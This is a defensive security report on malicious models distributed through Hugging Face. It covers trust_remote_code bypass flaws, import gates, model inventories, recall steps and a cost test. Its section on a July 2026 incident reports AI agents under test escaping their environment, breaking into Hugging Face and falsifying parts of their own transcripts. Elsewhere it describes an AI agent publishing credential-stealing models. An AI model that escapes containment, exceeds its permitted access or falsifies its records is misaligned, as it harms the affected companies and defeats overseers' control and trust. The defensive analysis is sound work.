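Databases differ on which versions have this flaw. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists all versions before 5.5.0, as does GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists only 5.2.0. A company that had moved to 5.3.0 to fix the first flaw would still have this one, and a security tool that relied only on the OSV entry would not report it.

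Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a related problem. It decided whether to allow a repository's code while downloading the files, but loaded the code in a later step. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), by researchers at the security company Zafran, describes two ways for code to reach the later step without being checked. Another researcher reported three more, which share one CVE number.

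In one of Zafran's cases, the library made two requests to the hub, and the repository could change between them. An attacker would have had about 0.3 seconds to make the change, so targeting a specific victim would have been very hard. But an attacker who controlled a popular repository could have repeatedly made brief changes until one fell between some user's two requests. Pinning prevents this attack because both requests then return the same revision.

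Pinning doesn't help with one of the other cases, when Diffusers loaded a model from a folder on the user's own disk. Because the library didn't download anything, it never reached the check and ran any custom component code in the folder. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), Hugging Face's advisory on the three related cases, lists every version before 0.38.0 as affected. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, so all the routes now pass through it.

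| Flaw | Why the check failed | First fixed version | Public since (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | A configuration entry led to code in a second repository | Transformers 5.3.0 (4 March) | 24 May |
| CVE-2026-5241 | The downloaded configuration overrode the user's setting | Transformers 5.5.0 | 3 June |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers checked the wrong repository, or skipped the check for a local folder | Diffusers 0.38.0 (30 April) | 7 May |
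| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the loader used different tests for custom code | Diffusers 0.38.0 | 14 May |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository could change between the check and the download | Diffusers 0.38.0 | 20 May |

Even if somebody has read a model's code, turning on `trust_remote_code` can still run a version they haven't read. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers sometimes fetches the newest version after the user has agreed to run the code, even if the code has changed since the library read the configuration. Transformers prints a warning with advice to pin a revision, but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

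PyTorch's restricted pickle loader had a similar failure in 2025, when a crafted file could run code even with the safe setting on. Given these cases, it would be unwise to rely on any single setting to keep a stranger's code from running on an important machine.

### Loading exactly what somebody checked

If the scanner and the server each download an approved model by name, they may get different files. The flaw in Diffusers gave an attacker 0.3 seconds to make a change, but a company that scans a model on Monday and downloads it again on Friday gives an attacker four days. An approval system should instead download the model once, scan that folder and copy the same folder to the internal store. The servers should load the model from there after comparing its hashes with the approval record.

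Saraf and Balassiano recommend internal copies for sensitive and production systems. An internal copy stays the same if the publisher changes or deletes the repository or loses the account. A proxy repository gives the same protection only for requests that name an approved revision, since it may otherwise fetch something new from the hub.

An internal copy of a model also needs a check for Python files. Before the fix, Diffusers users had less protection when they loaded an approved model from a local folder than when they downloaded it from the hub. Hugging Face's advisory suggests that users who can't upgrade immediately search their local folders for unexpected Python files. A check for code at import would already have found any such files.

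The servers that load models should have no access to the hub. Blocking that access would have stopped CVE-2026-4372 even on an old version of Transformers, because the server would have had to download the malicious code from a second repository. If a server can still reach the company's proxy, the proxy has to refuse every unapproved repository, or the code may arrive through it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes the security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, who lists control of outgoing traffic among the "unglamorous" defences that matter most now.

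Blocking access to the hub doesn't stop code already in the approved folder from running. Pluto Security therefore advises loading models in isolated containers with no passwords or outside connection, which limits the damage if harmful code runs.

Patching the loader is the only complete fix for these flaws, but many users are slow to do it. Nearly three months after Transformers 5.3.0 came out, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of versions that Pluto considers vulnerable. One reason may be that version 4 users had to move to version 5 to get the fix, and a major upgrade can break existing programs. Users also had little warning, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in only one line among routine fixes, and the official record didn't appear until 81 days later. A company that waited for the record before upgrading would have been exposed for those 81 days,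 when anyone could have worked out the flaw from the published fix.

A company could set minimum library versions in its import policy, currently Transformers 5.5.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0 for the flaws in the table, and refuse to run models on anything older. The rule has to cover copies of the libraries inside containers. The official record for CVE-2026-5241 lists several containers in Red Hat's OpenShift AI that needed new builds, and upgrading the library on developers' laptops would not have fixed them.

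### Checking saved copies again

A file can become suspicious after approval without changing. A reviewer in January 2026 would have had no reason to object to a model whose configuration contained the entry that CVE-2026-4372 exploits, because nobody had reported the flaw yet. Pluto Security now advises users to search all their saved configuration files for that entry and treat it as a warning sign in any file from the hub. Companies should also recheck their saved models when a scanner improves, when researchers name a malicious publisher, or when the import rules change.

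Artifactory applies its rules to saved copies only when two settings are turned on. The first makes the feature available throughout the installation but enforces nothing by itself, according to JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories*. The second is set in each policy. If an administrator adds a rule against a newly discovered malicious model but forgets the second setting, developers can still download the copy that Artifactory saved earlier. Setting this for each policy lets a company apply its malware rules to saved copies but not a new licence rule that would interrupt existing projects.

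JFrog's audit log now shows whether each download came from outside or from a saved copy. If a model turns out to be malicious, this helps the security team find people who received it long after the original import.

JFrog can also compare a saved package's hash with the one in its own catalogue, which may reveal that a file changed during download. By default, it skips the comparison if the catalogue has no hash for that version, but an administrator can create a stricter rule that blocks the package instead. A matching hash doesn't show that the original was safe. JFrog's instructions describe the comparison for packages in general, so a customer should test it on a model before relying on it.

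Blocking a saved copy stops further downloads from the proxy, but it doesn't remove the model from laptops that already have it or stop a server that has already loaded it from running it.

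## What does detection after import add?

A security team has to know which models are already on the company's laptops and servers, notice when one does something harmful, and clean up afterwards. Detection can catch a model that passed every check before import. But code in a model can steal passwords within seconds of loading, before anyone can respond to an alert.

### Keeping an inventory

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, data and software in an AI system. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AIBOM should contain at minimum. For each model, the list includes the name, version, producer, licence, file hash, an identifier (which can be a commit hash) and the lineage, meaning the earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from.

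An entry for an invented model might look like this:

```
Name:         support-router, version 1.3
Producer:     our customer support team
Identifier:   internal store, revision 40ce...
File hashes:  model.safetensors 7be2..., modeling.py 1c9a...
Lineage:      fine-tuned from examplelab/mail-sorter, revision b27d...
Part of:      customer support website
```

If `mail-sorter` turns out to be malicious, the team can use the lineage line to find `support-router`. Searching for the hash of the original weights would not find `support-router`, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

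A hash of the weights alone would satisfy the G7 list. A company should record the hash of every file, because a changed chat template or Python file doesn't affect the hash of the weights.

Companies can write an AIBOM in SPDX or CycloneDX, two existing formats for software inventories. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how volunteers and companies added 36 fields for AI and datasets to SPDX. For a recall, the format probably matters less than whether the import system fills in the fields automatically, because people forget to fill them in by hand.

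An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) describes what a system contains, but recalling a model also requires records of which servers run the system, which laptops downloaded the model and when each machine loaded it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and requiring an AIBOM for AI that a company buys. A purchased product can contain a malicious model that none of the company's staff downloaded.

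### Finding models that nobody registered

Some models will be missing from the inventory because they bypassed the gate. JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* describes a tool that searches for them in the company's JFrog repositories. It calls a model "managed" if every copy is either allowed in the company's catalogue or blocked by a policy, "unmanaged" if no copy is, and "partially managed" if only some are. These labels show whether somebody has made a decision about the model, not whether it is safe. A separate mark identifies models that JFrog's scanner flags as malicious.

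The tool scans only repositories that an administrator has selected, and it recognises only model packages. An empty results page may therefore mean that nobody selected the right repositories. The tool also won't find a GGUF file in somebody's downloads folder.

The company can search laptops and shared drives with ordinary file-management software. It can look for the Hugging Face cache, where folders are named after the models, and for file extensions such as `.safetensors`, `.gguf` and `.pth`. A search by extension misses renamed files, but the company can still identify a renamed GGUF file because it starts with the letters GGUF. Containers need a separate search because they may have weights inside them.

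Most unregistered models will be there because a developer wanted to try something. The team will probably find more of them if developers can register a model they already have without getting into trouble.

### Scanning stored models again

At ModelShield's speed of about 12 seconds per model, a company could rescan 500 stored models in less than two hours each time the scanner gets new rules. If the company records the scanner's version with each result, it can tell which models have passed only an old version.

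When researchers name a malicious account, the team can check its inventory without running a scan. It should search for the publisher and also for the hashes of the malicious files, because somebody may have uploaded the same files under another name, as happened with one of November's GGUF models.

When a rescan flags a model, somebody may already have loaded it. But most scanner alarms are false, so wiping every affected laptop right away would waste a lot of time. The team can immediately block further downloads, which is easy to undo, and have someone examine the file before taking more disruptive steps.

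### Watching what a model does

A server that runs a model reads the weights, receives requests and returns answers. It rarely needs to open a command shell, download a program, read a file of cloud keys or connect to an unfamiliar address. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has rules that look for these actions. The same rules would raise many false alarms on a developer's laptop, where people routinely open shells and download programs. A narrower rule for laptops could look for a shell started by the Python program that loads a model.

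Monitoring outgoing connections works best on servers, which usually need to reach only a few addresses. November's credential stealer sent its data to Hugging Face, so the address alone might not have revealed it, but a team could have noticed uploads from a server that should only download models.

If an attacker has altered a model's answers, the model's processes and connections can still look normal. The Australian guidance suggests monitoring inputs and outputs for unusual results that might indicate a backdoor. Such monitoring would probably have caught the Mir2k models, which began every answer with a PowerShell command, but it would be much less likely to catch a model that gives a false bank account number in one email out of 100,000.

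The company could catch the false account number by comparing every account number in an outgoing email with its own supplier records and holding the email if any don't match. To set up this check, the company has to anticipate this particular harm, but it doesn't have to guess the trigger.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The attack shows how monitoring performed against a fast and persistent intruder, although it didn't involve importing a malicious model.

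According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals and discovered the intrusion when the system connected several of them. Crystal Morin of the cloud security company Sysdig, quoted by Mascellino, credits monitoring of behaviour inside the infrastructure rather than defences at its edge.

The response was slower. The alert wasn't rated critical, so on-call staff weren't called immediately, and Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

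Detection may be only part of the reason the attack ended. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers the wider campaign from 9 to 13 July and describes how the company intervened to stop it.

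Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model. According to the later account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking benchmark. This is reassuring for people who downloaded models that week, although Hugging Face was investigating its own systems. A company that had recorded a model's file hashes before July could check for itself by downloading the same revision again and comparing the hashes.

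The volume of activity made the attack hard to follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, an account reproduced by skybrian on a personal link site, reports that the few that worked were hidden among thousands of failures. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its logs and says this took hours instead of days.

Commercial AI services refused to help with that analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to vet a model for this purpose before they need one. This advice matters for a company with a strict import gate, which would otherwise have to start its approval process during an incident.

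AI analysis also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of their reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also found that the attacking agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Those transcripts came from OpenAI, not from Hugging Face's logs. Still, a security team shouldn't rely entirely on logs stored on a machine that an attacker controlled. Sending each log entry to a separate server as soon as the machine writes it makes later tampering easier to spot.

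### Passwords can disappear in seconds

Even an alert that reaches someone within minutes can be too late to protect passwords. In one attack on a server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, the attacker read 12 stored secrets in 22 seconds and copied a database in 113 seconds, according to Sysdig figures reported by the security site ZeroHunt. These figures are second-hand and cover a single attack, and the attacker entered through a flaw in marimo rather than through a model. But harmful code in a model could work just as quickly if it ran on a machine with the same access.

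If an engineer opens an alert five minutes after the first secret is read, the attacker will have had all 12 secrets for more than four and a half minutes. In this case the cloud provider's log didn't prevent the loss, but it recorded every read, so the company could find out later what it had lost.

A fast response can still limit how the attacker uses the stolen secrets. The attack on the marimo server took just under an hour, so revoking the keys after ten minutes might have prevented some of the later steps, though it would not have saved the database.

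Software can respond faster than a person by cutting a machine off from the network as soon as a rule matches. This is reasonable for a test machine, where a false alarm does little harm, but on a production server a false alarm could take a product offline. If a person has to make the decision, the company should authorise the on-call engineer to shut systems down without first finding a manager. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends agreeing on this authority in advance.

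### Loading models where there is little to steal

Isolation reduces the damage when detection is too slow. If a model runs in a container with no passwords, developer files or internet access, a credential stealer hidden in the model finds nothing useful and cannot send anything out.

Cloud machines can often request temporary credentials from the cloud provider while they run, even if the company has removed saved passwords, so it also has to block those requests from the model's environment. Hugging Face lists blocking them among its defensive priorities after the July attack, along with using credentials that expire quickly. A stolen key that expires after 15 minutes is useless the next day, but an attacker's program may use it immediately.

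Many products can't run in complete isolation. An assistant that sends email, for example, needs access to an email account. The company can keep the password in a separate program and let the model's container send that program only requests such as "send this message to this address". Code in the model then can't read the password. It could still request harmful emails, so the separate program should limit the recipients and the number of messages.

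Isolation can also fail. One version of October's mining software could break out of a container. A virtual machine has stronger separation, so it is safer for a model from an unknown publisher. Isolation also doesn't stop false answers from reaching people, because the product has to deliver the model's answers.

### A recall after nine days

Suppose a company imports `examplelab/mail-sorter` on 2 March. The model comes with Python code, which an engineer reads and approves. On 11 March Hugging Face disables the repository. A security company reports that a disguised line in the code sends the machine's environment variables, which may include passwords, to an outside server whenever somebody loads the model.

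The importing company might not notice that the model has been removed from the hub, because its proxy still has a saved copy and nothing stops working. A daily job that checks whether each model in the company's inventory is still on the hub would catch this. Publishers also delete harmless models, so the team has to find out why this one disappeared, but it can block the model in the meantime.

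The team first stops the proxy from delivering the saved copy and moves one copy to isolated storage. It needs this copy because the hub's page is no longer available and the file hashes will help it find other copies.

Next, it lists the machines that downloaded the model. The proxy's log covers downloads through the proxy. For others, the team can check each machine's Hugging Face cache, which keeps download records with timestamps, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security company that published advice on the fake Privacy Filter. A search for the file hashes finds renamed copies, and the inventory shows which models somebody made from `mail-sorter`. The results might look like this:

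| Copy | How the team found it | Did anyone load it? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build server | Proxy log | Yes, on 2 March, with a key for publishing the company's software | Revokes the key, checks everything published since then and rebuilds the server |
| First laptop | Proxy log | Yes, on 3 March, with a cloud key in its settings | Revokes the key, searches the cloud logs for its use and rebuilds the laptop |
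| Second laptop | Download record in the cache | No | Deletes the files |
| `support-router`, a fine-tuned copy | Lineage entry in the inventory | Yes, every day, in a container without passwords or internet access | Takes it offline and trains a replacement from a clean model |
| Renamed copy on a shared drive | Search for file hashes | Unknown, because the drive keeps no access log | Deletes it and treats everyone with access as possibly affected |

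The team should revoke the keys before doing most of this searching, because an attacker can use them while the team looks for copies. It should revoke them from a machine that never held the model. It then has to check how each key was used between the first load and its revocation. An attacker with a cloud key might have created a second key or a new user account, and either could keep working after the company revokes the first key.

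`support-router` needs a separate check. The employee who fine-tuned it may have copied `mail-sorter`'s Python file into the new folder, and comparing file hashes would show this. Deleting the file would stop the password theft, but the publisher has proved untrustworthy, and the original weights could contain a backdoor that survived fine-tuning. It is therefore safer to train the replacement from another model.

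Tech Jacks Solutions also recommends blocking the attacker's addresses and logging any attempt to contact them. An attempt after the clean-up would mean the team missed a copy.

SANS's advice on the July attack also applies to the build server and the first laptop. SANS recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct everything the attacker did. The company has to choose those copies carefully, because a backup made after 2 March may contain `mail-sorter`.

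Much of this recall would fail without good records. Without the lineage entry, `support-router` would probably stay in use, because neither its name nor its weights match the original's. The team would miss the renamed copy if it had no file hashes. With no record of which programs ran on each laptop, it couldn't confirm that the second laptop never loaded the model, and would have to rebuild that one too. A company that deleted its logs after seven days would have none left from 2 and 3 March, when both affected machines loaded the model.

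A company with no inventory and no logs can still replace every password and key that its developers' machines might have held. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked in July. Replacing them all is disruptive, but it prevents further use of the old ones even if the team never learns which ones the attacker took. Replacement doesn't show what the attacker already used them to copy, so the company may not know which customers to warn.

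## How do blocking and detection compare in protection and cost?

Refusing a malicious model costs far less than cleaning up after one. But nearly every model developers request is harmless, and a company that checks them all pays for both the checks and the mistaken refusals. Whether blocking is worth the money depends on which attacks a rule would catch and how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

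### The 2026 attacks against six controls

Published accounts of the year's attacks give enough detail to work out what most controls would have done, although nobody has tested them all side by side. The table assumes that every request passes through the company's gate, which applies one of these rules:

- The publisher allowlist admits a few established accounts by exact name.
- The safe-format rule accepts weights only as safetensors or GGUF, and has no condition on scripts or Python code.
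- The age rule holds each revision until it has been public for seven days.
- The scan rule refuses anything that Hugging Face's scanners flag.
- The signature rule accepts only signatures from a short list of publishers.

Detection after import counts as stopping an attack only if it would have ended the attack before the attacker got what they wanted.

| Attack | Publisher allowlist | Safe-format rule | Seven-day age rule | Scan result | Required signature | Detection after import |
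|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell, March | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Unclear |
| Six repositories by anthfu, April | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Unclear |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Unclear |
| `qwen2-tiny` and the other miners, September and October | Stopped | Unclear | Unclear | Not stopped | Stopped | Unclear |
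| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, by the AI agent, November | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Not stopped |
| `mistral-7b-utterance`, by the AI agent, November | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Two GGUF models by Mir2k, November | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Unclear |
| Three GGUF models by timdedid, November | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Unclear |

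The allowlist and signature columns look perfect because every attacker used an account that no company would have listed, and none had a trusted publisher's signing key. An attacker who took over a listed account would get past the allowlist, and one who could also sign as the publisher would get past the signature rule too.

A company that applied its allowlist only to Hugging Face could still have received the timdedid file that Cornelißen found on Ollama.

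**Safe formats.** `qwen2-tiny` and `mistral-7b-utterance` contained no weights, so whether a safe-format rule blocks them depends on how the company words it. A rule that only bans certain formats lets both through, while one that requires at least one safetensors or GGUF file blocks both.

The five GGUF models got through because the rule accepts GGUF. A company that accepted only safetensors would have refused them. Düzgün points out that nobody can append a program to a safetensors file in the same way, because the loader rejects files with leftover bytes. But safetensors models can also have poisoned chat templates. Düzgün also cites EvilModel, a 2021 project that hid malware in the low bits of a model's weights, which leaves no extra bytes for the loader to detect. An attacker could in principle combine these methods by using a template that makes the model print a command for extracting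 the malware.

The age rule would have released anthfu's six repositories on 1 May, six days before HiddenLayer's report. HiddenLayer gives no removal date, so the table cell is based on the assumption that they were still online. The published account of the miners gives no upload date for `qwen2-tiny`. The rule would only just have blocked timdedid's uploads, the earliest of which was seven days old when Faisal reported the takedown.

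When researchers found the fake Qwen2, some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported "No issue" and the others still had it queued, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. A gate that blocks only flagged models would have let it in, but one that waits for every scanner to finish might have held it. Nobody has published scan results for anthfu's repositories or the fake Privacy Filter. The scanners may well have caught the two malicious pickles in `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. They probably missed timdedid's templates, since they missed similar ones in Fogel and colleagues' tests.

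**Detection.** The miners are the most encouraging case, because nine machines stopped mining after about six minutes. If an administrator stopped the mining, the attacker gained almost nothing from those machines. But some versions also opened a reverse shell, and Antipov warns that deleting the miner doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

The fake Privacy Filter requested administrator rights and could wait up to a minute before starting the password stealer, so security software had some chance to interrupt it. However, HiddenLayer found that the stealer tried to disable two Windows features that security programs use to observe other programs. The AI agent's code read the machine's secrets and uploaded them immediately, so an alert would have come too late.

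Whether detection could have prevented harm from Mir2k's models depends on when a company downloaded them. A company with a copy from before the templates changed on 26 November could have found it by searching its machines after Düzgün's report, and deleted it before it did any harm.

### A cost test

A simple formula shows when it pays to check a request for a model:

```
p(1 - m)L  >  (1 - p)fB + c

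p = chance that the requested model is malicious
m = share of malicious models that the gate misses
L = loss avoided by stopping one malicious model
f = share of harmless models that the gate wrongly blocks
B = cost of one false block
c = cost of checking one request
```

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. The right side is the average cost of false blocks plus the cost of the check.

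In an invented example, one requested model in 50,000 is malicious, the gate misses 10% of those, and stopping one avoids a loss of $2 million. The expected benefit is $36 per request (1/50,000 × 0.9 × $2,000,000). Each check costs $5, and each false block costs $200 of a developer's time. If the gate wrongly blocks 2% of harmless models, the total cost is about $9 per request ($4 + $5), so checking saves money. If it wrongly blocks 20%, the cost rises to about $45 ($40 + $5) and checking loses money. The break-even false-block rate is 15.5%.

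In the table, the required signature did as well as the allowlist, but it does badly when costs are weighed against benefits. If it stops every malicious model but also blocks nearly every harmless one, because so few publishers sign, the benefit rises to $40 per request and the cost to about $205. The benefit of an equally effective allowlist would exceed its cost as long as it wrongly refused fewer than about one in six harmless requests.

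The result depends most on p, which nobody knows. Düzgün's five malicious models amounted to about one in every 650,000 repositories on Hugging Face. At that rate, the benefit in the first example would fall to less than $3. Ali and Case confirmed eight malicious models among 10,000 recent ones, which would raise the benefit to $1,440. Neither rate is right for a company. Developers mostly request well-known models, which are probably less risky than a random recent upload, but attackers also try to get their models noticed. A company whose developers often try popular new "uncensored" models should assume a higher p than one that keeps using the same few models from large laboratories.

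L is easy to overestimate because it should include only the extra loss that blocking avoids compared with finding the model later. If good monitoring and isolation already limit a $2 million incident to $500,000, the gate can save only that $500,000. The benefit then falls to $9 per request, about the same as the cost at a 2% false-block rate. Good detection and a good gate therefore each reduce how much the other can save.

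Reducing the cost of each false block can help as much as reducing the number of false blocks. In 2025, about 21% of popular Hugging Face repositories offered a pickle file but no safer format. If the gate blocks them all and each block costs $200, the total cost is about $47 per request. If the company automatically converts harmless pickles on an isolated machine and each delay costs $20, the total falls to about $9, even though the gate initially blocks the same models.

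The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as running a proxy. In the example with a 2% false-block rate, the net benefit is $27 per request. A company that checks 500 models a year gains $13,500, so a gate that costs $50,000 a year to run wouldn't pay for itself.

### Why block first

Blocking avoids the clean-up that follows a credential stealer. HiddenLayer told victims of the fake Privacy Filter to wipe the machine, change their passwords, cancel browser and Discord sessions, move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet and search old network records for other affected machines. By contrast, a developer whose request the gate refuses has to find another model or ask for a waiver. Detection can also come too late, because an attacker can copy passwords within seconds, as on the marimo server, and no later alert can undo that.

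Companies that sell gates make a broader claim. JFrog's *Block risky Open-Source Components Before They Enter Your Software Supply Chain*, a sales sheet for Curation, contrasts blocking with "reactive" tools and cites a finding by the research firm Forrester of 65% fewer critical vulnerabilities in production. JFrog doesn't state who paid for the research or how many companies it covered. The figure concerns vulnerabilities, which are usually accidental software flaws, so it isn't evidence about malicious models. JFrog also gives no false-block rate, which a buyer needs to calculate the right side of the cost test.

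One customer quotation on the sheet undermines the contrast with reactive tools. A security executive at an unnamed financial company praises Curation for shutting down recent attacks within minutes "once discovered", so someone had to detect those attacks before Curation could block them. Rules based on known malicious packages always depend on someone detecting the attack first, though not necessarily inside the company. An allowlist or an age rule can block an attack that nobody has identified yet.

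### Why rely on detection

Attackers can design around any gate's rules. Mir2k followed its uncompressed trojan with about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. A flaw in the loading software can also defeat a rule that was sound when the company adopted it. Zafran reported two of the flaws in Diffusers to Hugging Face on 19 March, and a fix took about six weeks, according to Mascellino. During that time, a company that relied on `trust_remote_code` to keep out repository code was less protected than it thought. Detection can also find models that never passed through the gate.

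Crystal Morin of Sysdig, whom Mascellino quotes, wants security teams to check that they can detect an application starting a container with unusually high privileges. She also recommends backing up model weights as carefully as databases. Sumo Logic's security chief, Jeremy Powell, calls for detection as fast as the attack. Sysdig sells security monitoring and Sumo Logic sells log management software, so both have as much commercial interest in detection as JFrog has in blocking. Their advice is still sensible, but keeping up with an attack may mean responding within a few seconds, which only an automatic system can do.

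A security team that monitors only for unfamiliar addresses would miss data sent to Hugging Face, as in the AI agent's attack and the JavaScript attack Satou described. ThreatRoundup's article on the AI agent suggests a better measure, letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that add files to a repository. This would have stopped the AI agent's code from sending out the secrets even after a developer had loaded the model. It is a form of blocking, but it acts after import and doesn't require anyone to judge which models are safe.

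### Delay and workarounds

A gate can also reduce security if people bypass it. Suppose a quarter of the developers who are refused a malicious model get it some other way. A gate that catches 90% of malicious models then prevents only 67.5% of the harm, and the benefit in the first example falls from $36 to $27. Developers who bypass the gate once may also bypass it for their next model, without asking first.

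The best field evidence on bypassing blocks comes from software packages. Sonatype, which sells proxies, attributes most of the traffic that bypasses them to configuration mistakes. Its cases therefore show that blocks can be bypassed, but not that developers were angry about delays. Santos-Grueiro's study of pnpm is more relevant, because about 6% of the projects that had turned on the rule against suspicious releases had exempted whole packages from it.

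Neither source measures how long people wait for a model. JFrog calls manual approvals "slow, error-prone" and promises to replace them with automatic rules, but gives no waiting times or error rates. A company can measure its own waiting times by recording when each developer asks for a model and when an answer arrives. It can also record whether the developer still wants the model by then, because most logs count an approval after three weeks as a success even if the project no longer needs the model.

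Blocking also affects some teams more than others. A team that uses one standard chat model may never have a model refused, while a team testing new designs gets refusals every week because those models often need their publishers' code. The problem extends beyond Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines custom loading code on five platforms and covers a second setting that allows it, `trust_repo`. A company whose rule covers only `trust_remote_code` would annoy the team testing new designs and still let code run through `trust_repo`.

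### Do allowlists favour large publishers?

Lists of approved publishers probably favor large companies. Administrators list the names they know, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. A small laboratory gets added only if somebody at the company using the list wants its model enough to file a request, and developers are less likely to try a model that requires paperwork. If many companies use similar lists, the large publishers get more users, which makes them look even safer to the next administrator.

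Signature rules may add to this effect, because the publishers known to sign their models include Nvidia and IBM. The volunteers who make GGUF copies would also be at a disadvantage.

Allowlists can create a security risk as well as being unfair. If thousands of companies trust the same dozen accounts, stealing one becomes much more valuable. The attackers of 2026 didn't need to steal trusted accounts because new accounts worked well enough, but wider use of allowlists would give them a reason to try.

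A company could reduce the bias by listing reviewed revisions as well as publishers. A university's model could then be approved based on its files, without the company having to trust the university's later uploads. The company could also publish what it expects from a model. The joint government guidance of March 2026 suggests looking for details of the training data, safety evaluations and known limitations, which a small laboratory can provide as well as a large one. But someone has to read that material, and a company with no time for reviews will go back to a list of well-known publishers.

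### What eight governments recommend

In March 2026 Australia expanded its guidance on AI supply chains together with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies write that preventative measures are "often more effective than detection for data risks". Companies that sell gates could easily quote this out of context, because the sentence is in the chapter on data and concerns problems such as poisoned training sets. The agencies make no such comparison for models.

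For models, the agencies advise organisations to "validate them at the point of retrieval and continuously monitor their performance" (NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the guidance). They recommend both measures without ranking one above the other.

According to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the March update added a section on quarantining and testing data before internal use, and another on testing the performance of models initially and periodically. It would be reasonable to quarantine models too, but the agencies explicitly give that instruction only for data.

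Some of their advice on models does favour prevention. They recommend approving and recording specific versions, and they say that safe file formats "rarely have significant downsides". That is less true for a company that wants an old model available only as a pickle than for someone choosing how to save a new one. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work, and they leave each organisation to set priorities according to its own risks.

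### A bank, a start-up and a laboratory

The cost test gives different answers for different organisations. These values are invented too, and each gate misses 10% of malicious models:

| Organisation | Chance of a malicious model | Loss avoided | False-block rate | Cost of a false block | Cost of a check | Benefit per request | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 in 50,000 | $20 million | 20% | $500 | $50 | $360 | $150 |
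| Five-person start-up | 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 | 5% | $100 | $5 | $3.60 | $10 |
| Research laboratory, ordinary machines | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | 40% | $200 | $5 | $180 | $85 |
| Research laboratory, isolated machines | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 40% | $200 | $5 | $9 | $85 |

**The bank** should refuse unknown models by default. It has enough staff for a person to review each request, and even a fairly clumsy approval process is worthwhile because one stolen key could expose customers' accounts. The bank should approve exact revisions, keep its own copies and allow production servers to load only those copies.

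The bank still needs detection because the gate misses 10% of malicious models. Those models cause an average loss of $40 per request, or $20,000 a year for 500 requests. That loss is too small to justify hiring a security team, but a bank normally has one already, so the extra cost is mainly for rules to detect unusual model behaviour. The team should also look for models inside products the bank buys, because those models never pass through the gate.

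**The start-up** has little reason to buy a gate. Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan would cost five people $12,000 a year at the advertised price. If they request 100 models a year, the gate in the table would prevent an average of $360 in losses a year.

The founders can get much of the protection from free settings. PyTorch 2.6 and later refuse the kind of malicious pickles that the AI agent published, and Transformers blocks that agent's attempt to escape through the chat template, as ThreatRoundup explains. With `trust_remote_code` off as well, none of the attacks in `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` would have worked. The founders should also pin each model to a revision and wait a week before trying anything from a stranger. If these habits cost almost nothing per request and wrongly block one harmless model in a hundred, their average cost is about $1, less than the $3.60 benefit.

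Detection is a weak option for a company with nobody on call. Hugging Face lost time in July because an alert didn't reach its on-call staff, and a company of five founders is unlikely to respond faster on a weekend. It makes more sense for them to load new models in a container with no keys in it. If losing $200,000 would close the business, avoiding that risk is also worth somewhat more than the $3.60 average.

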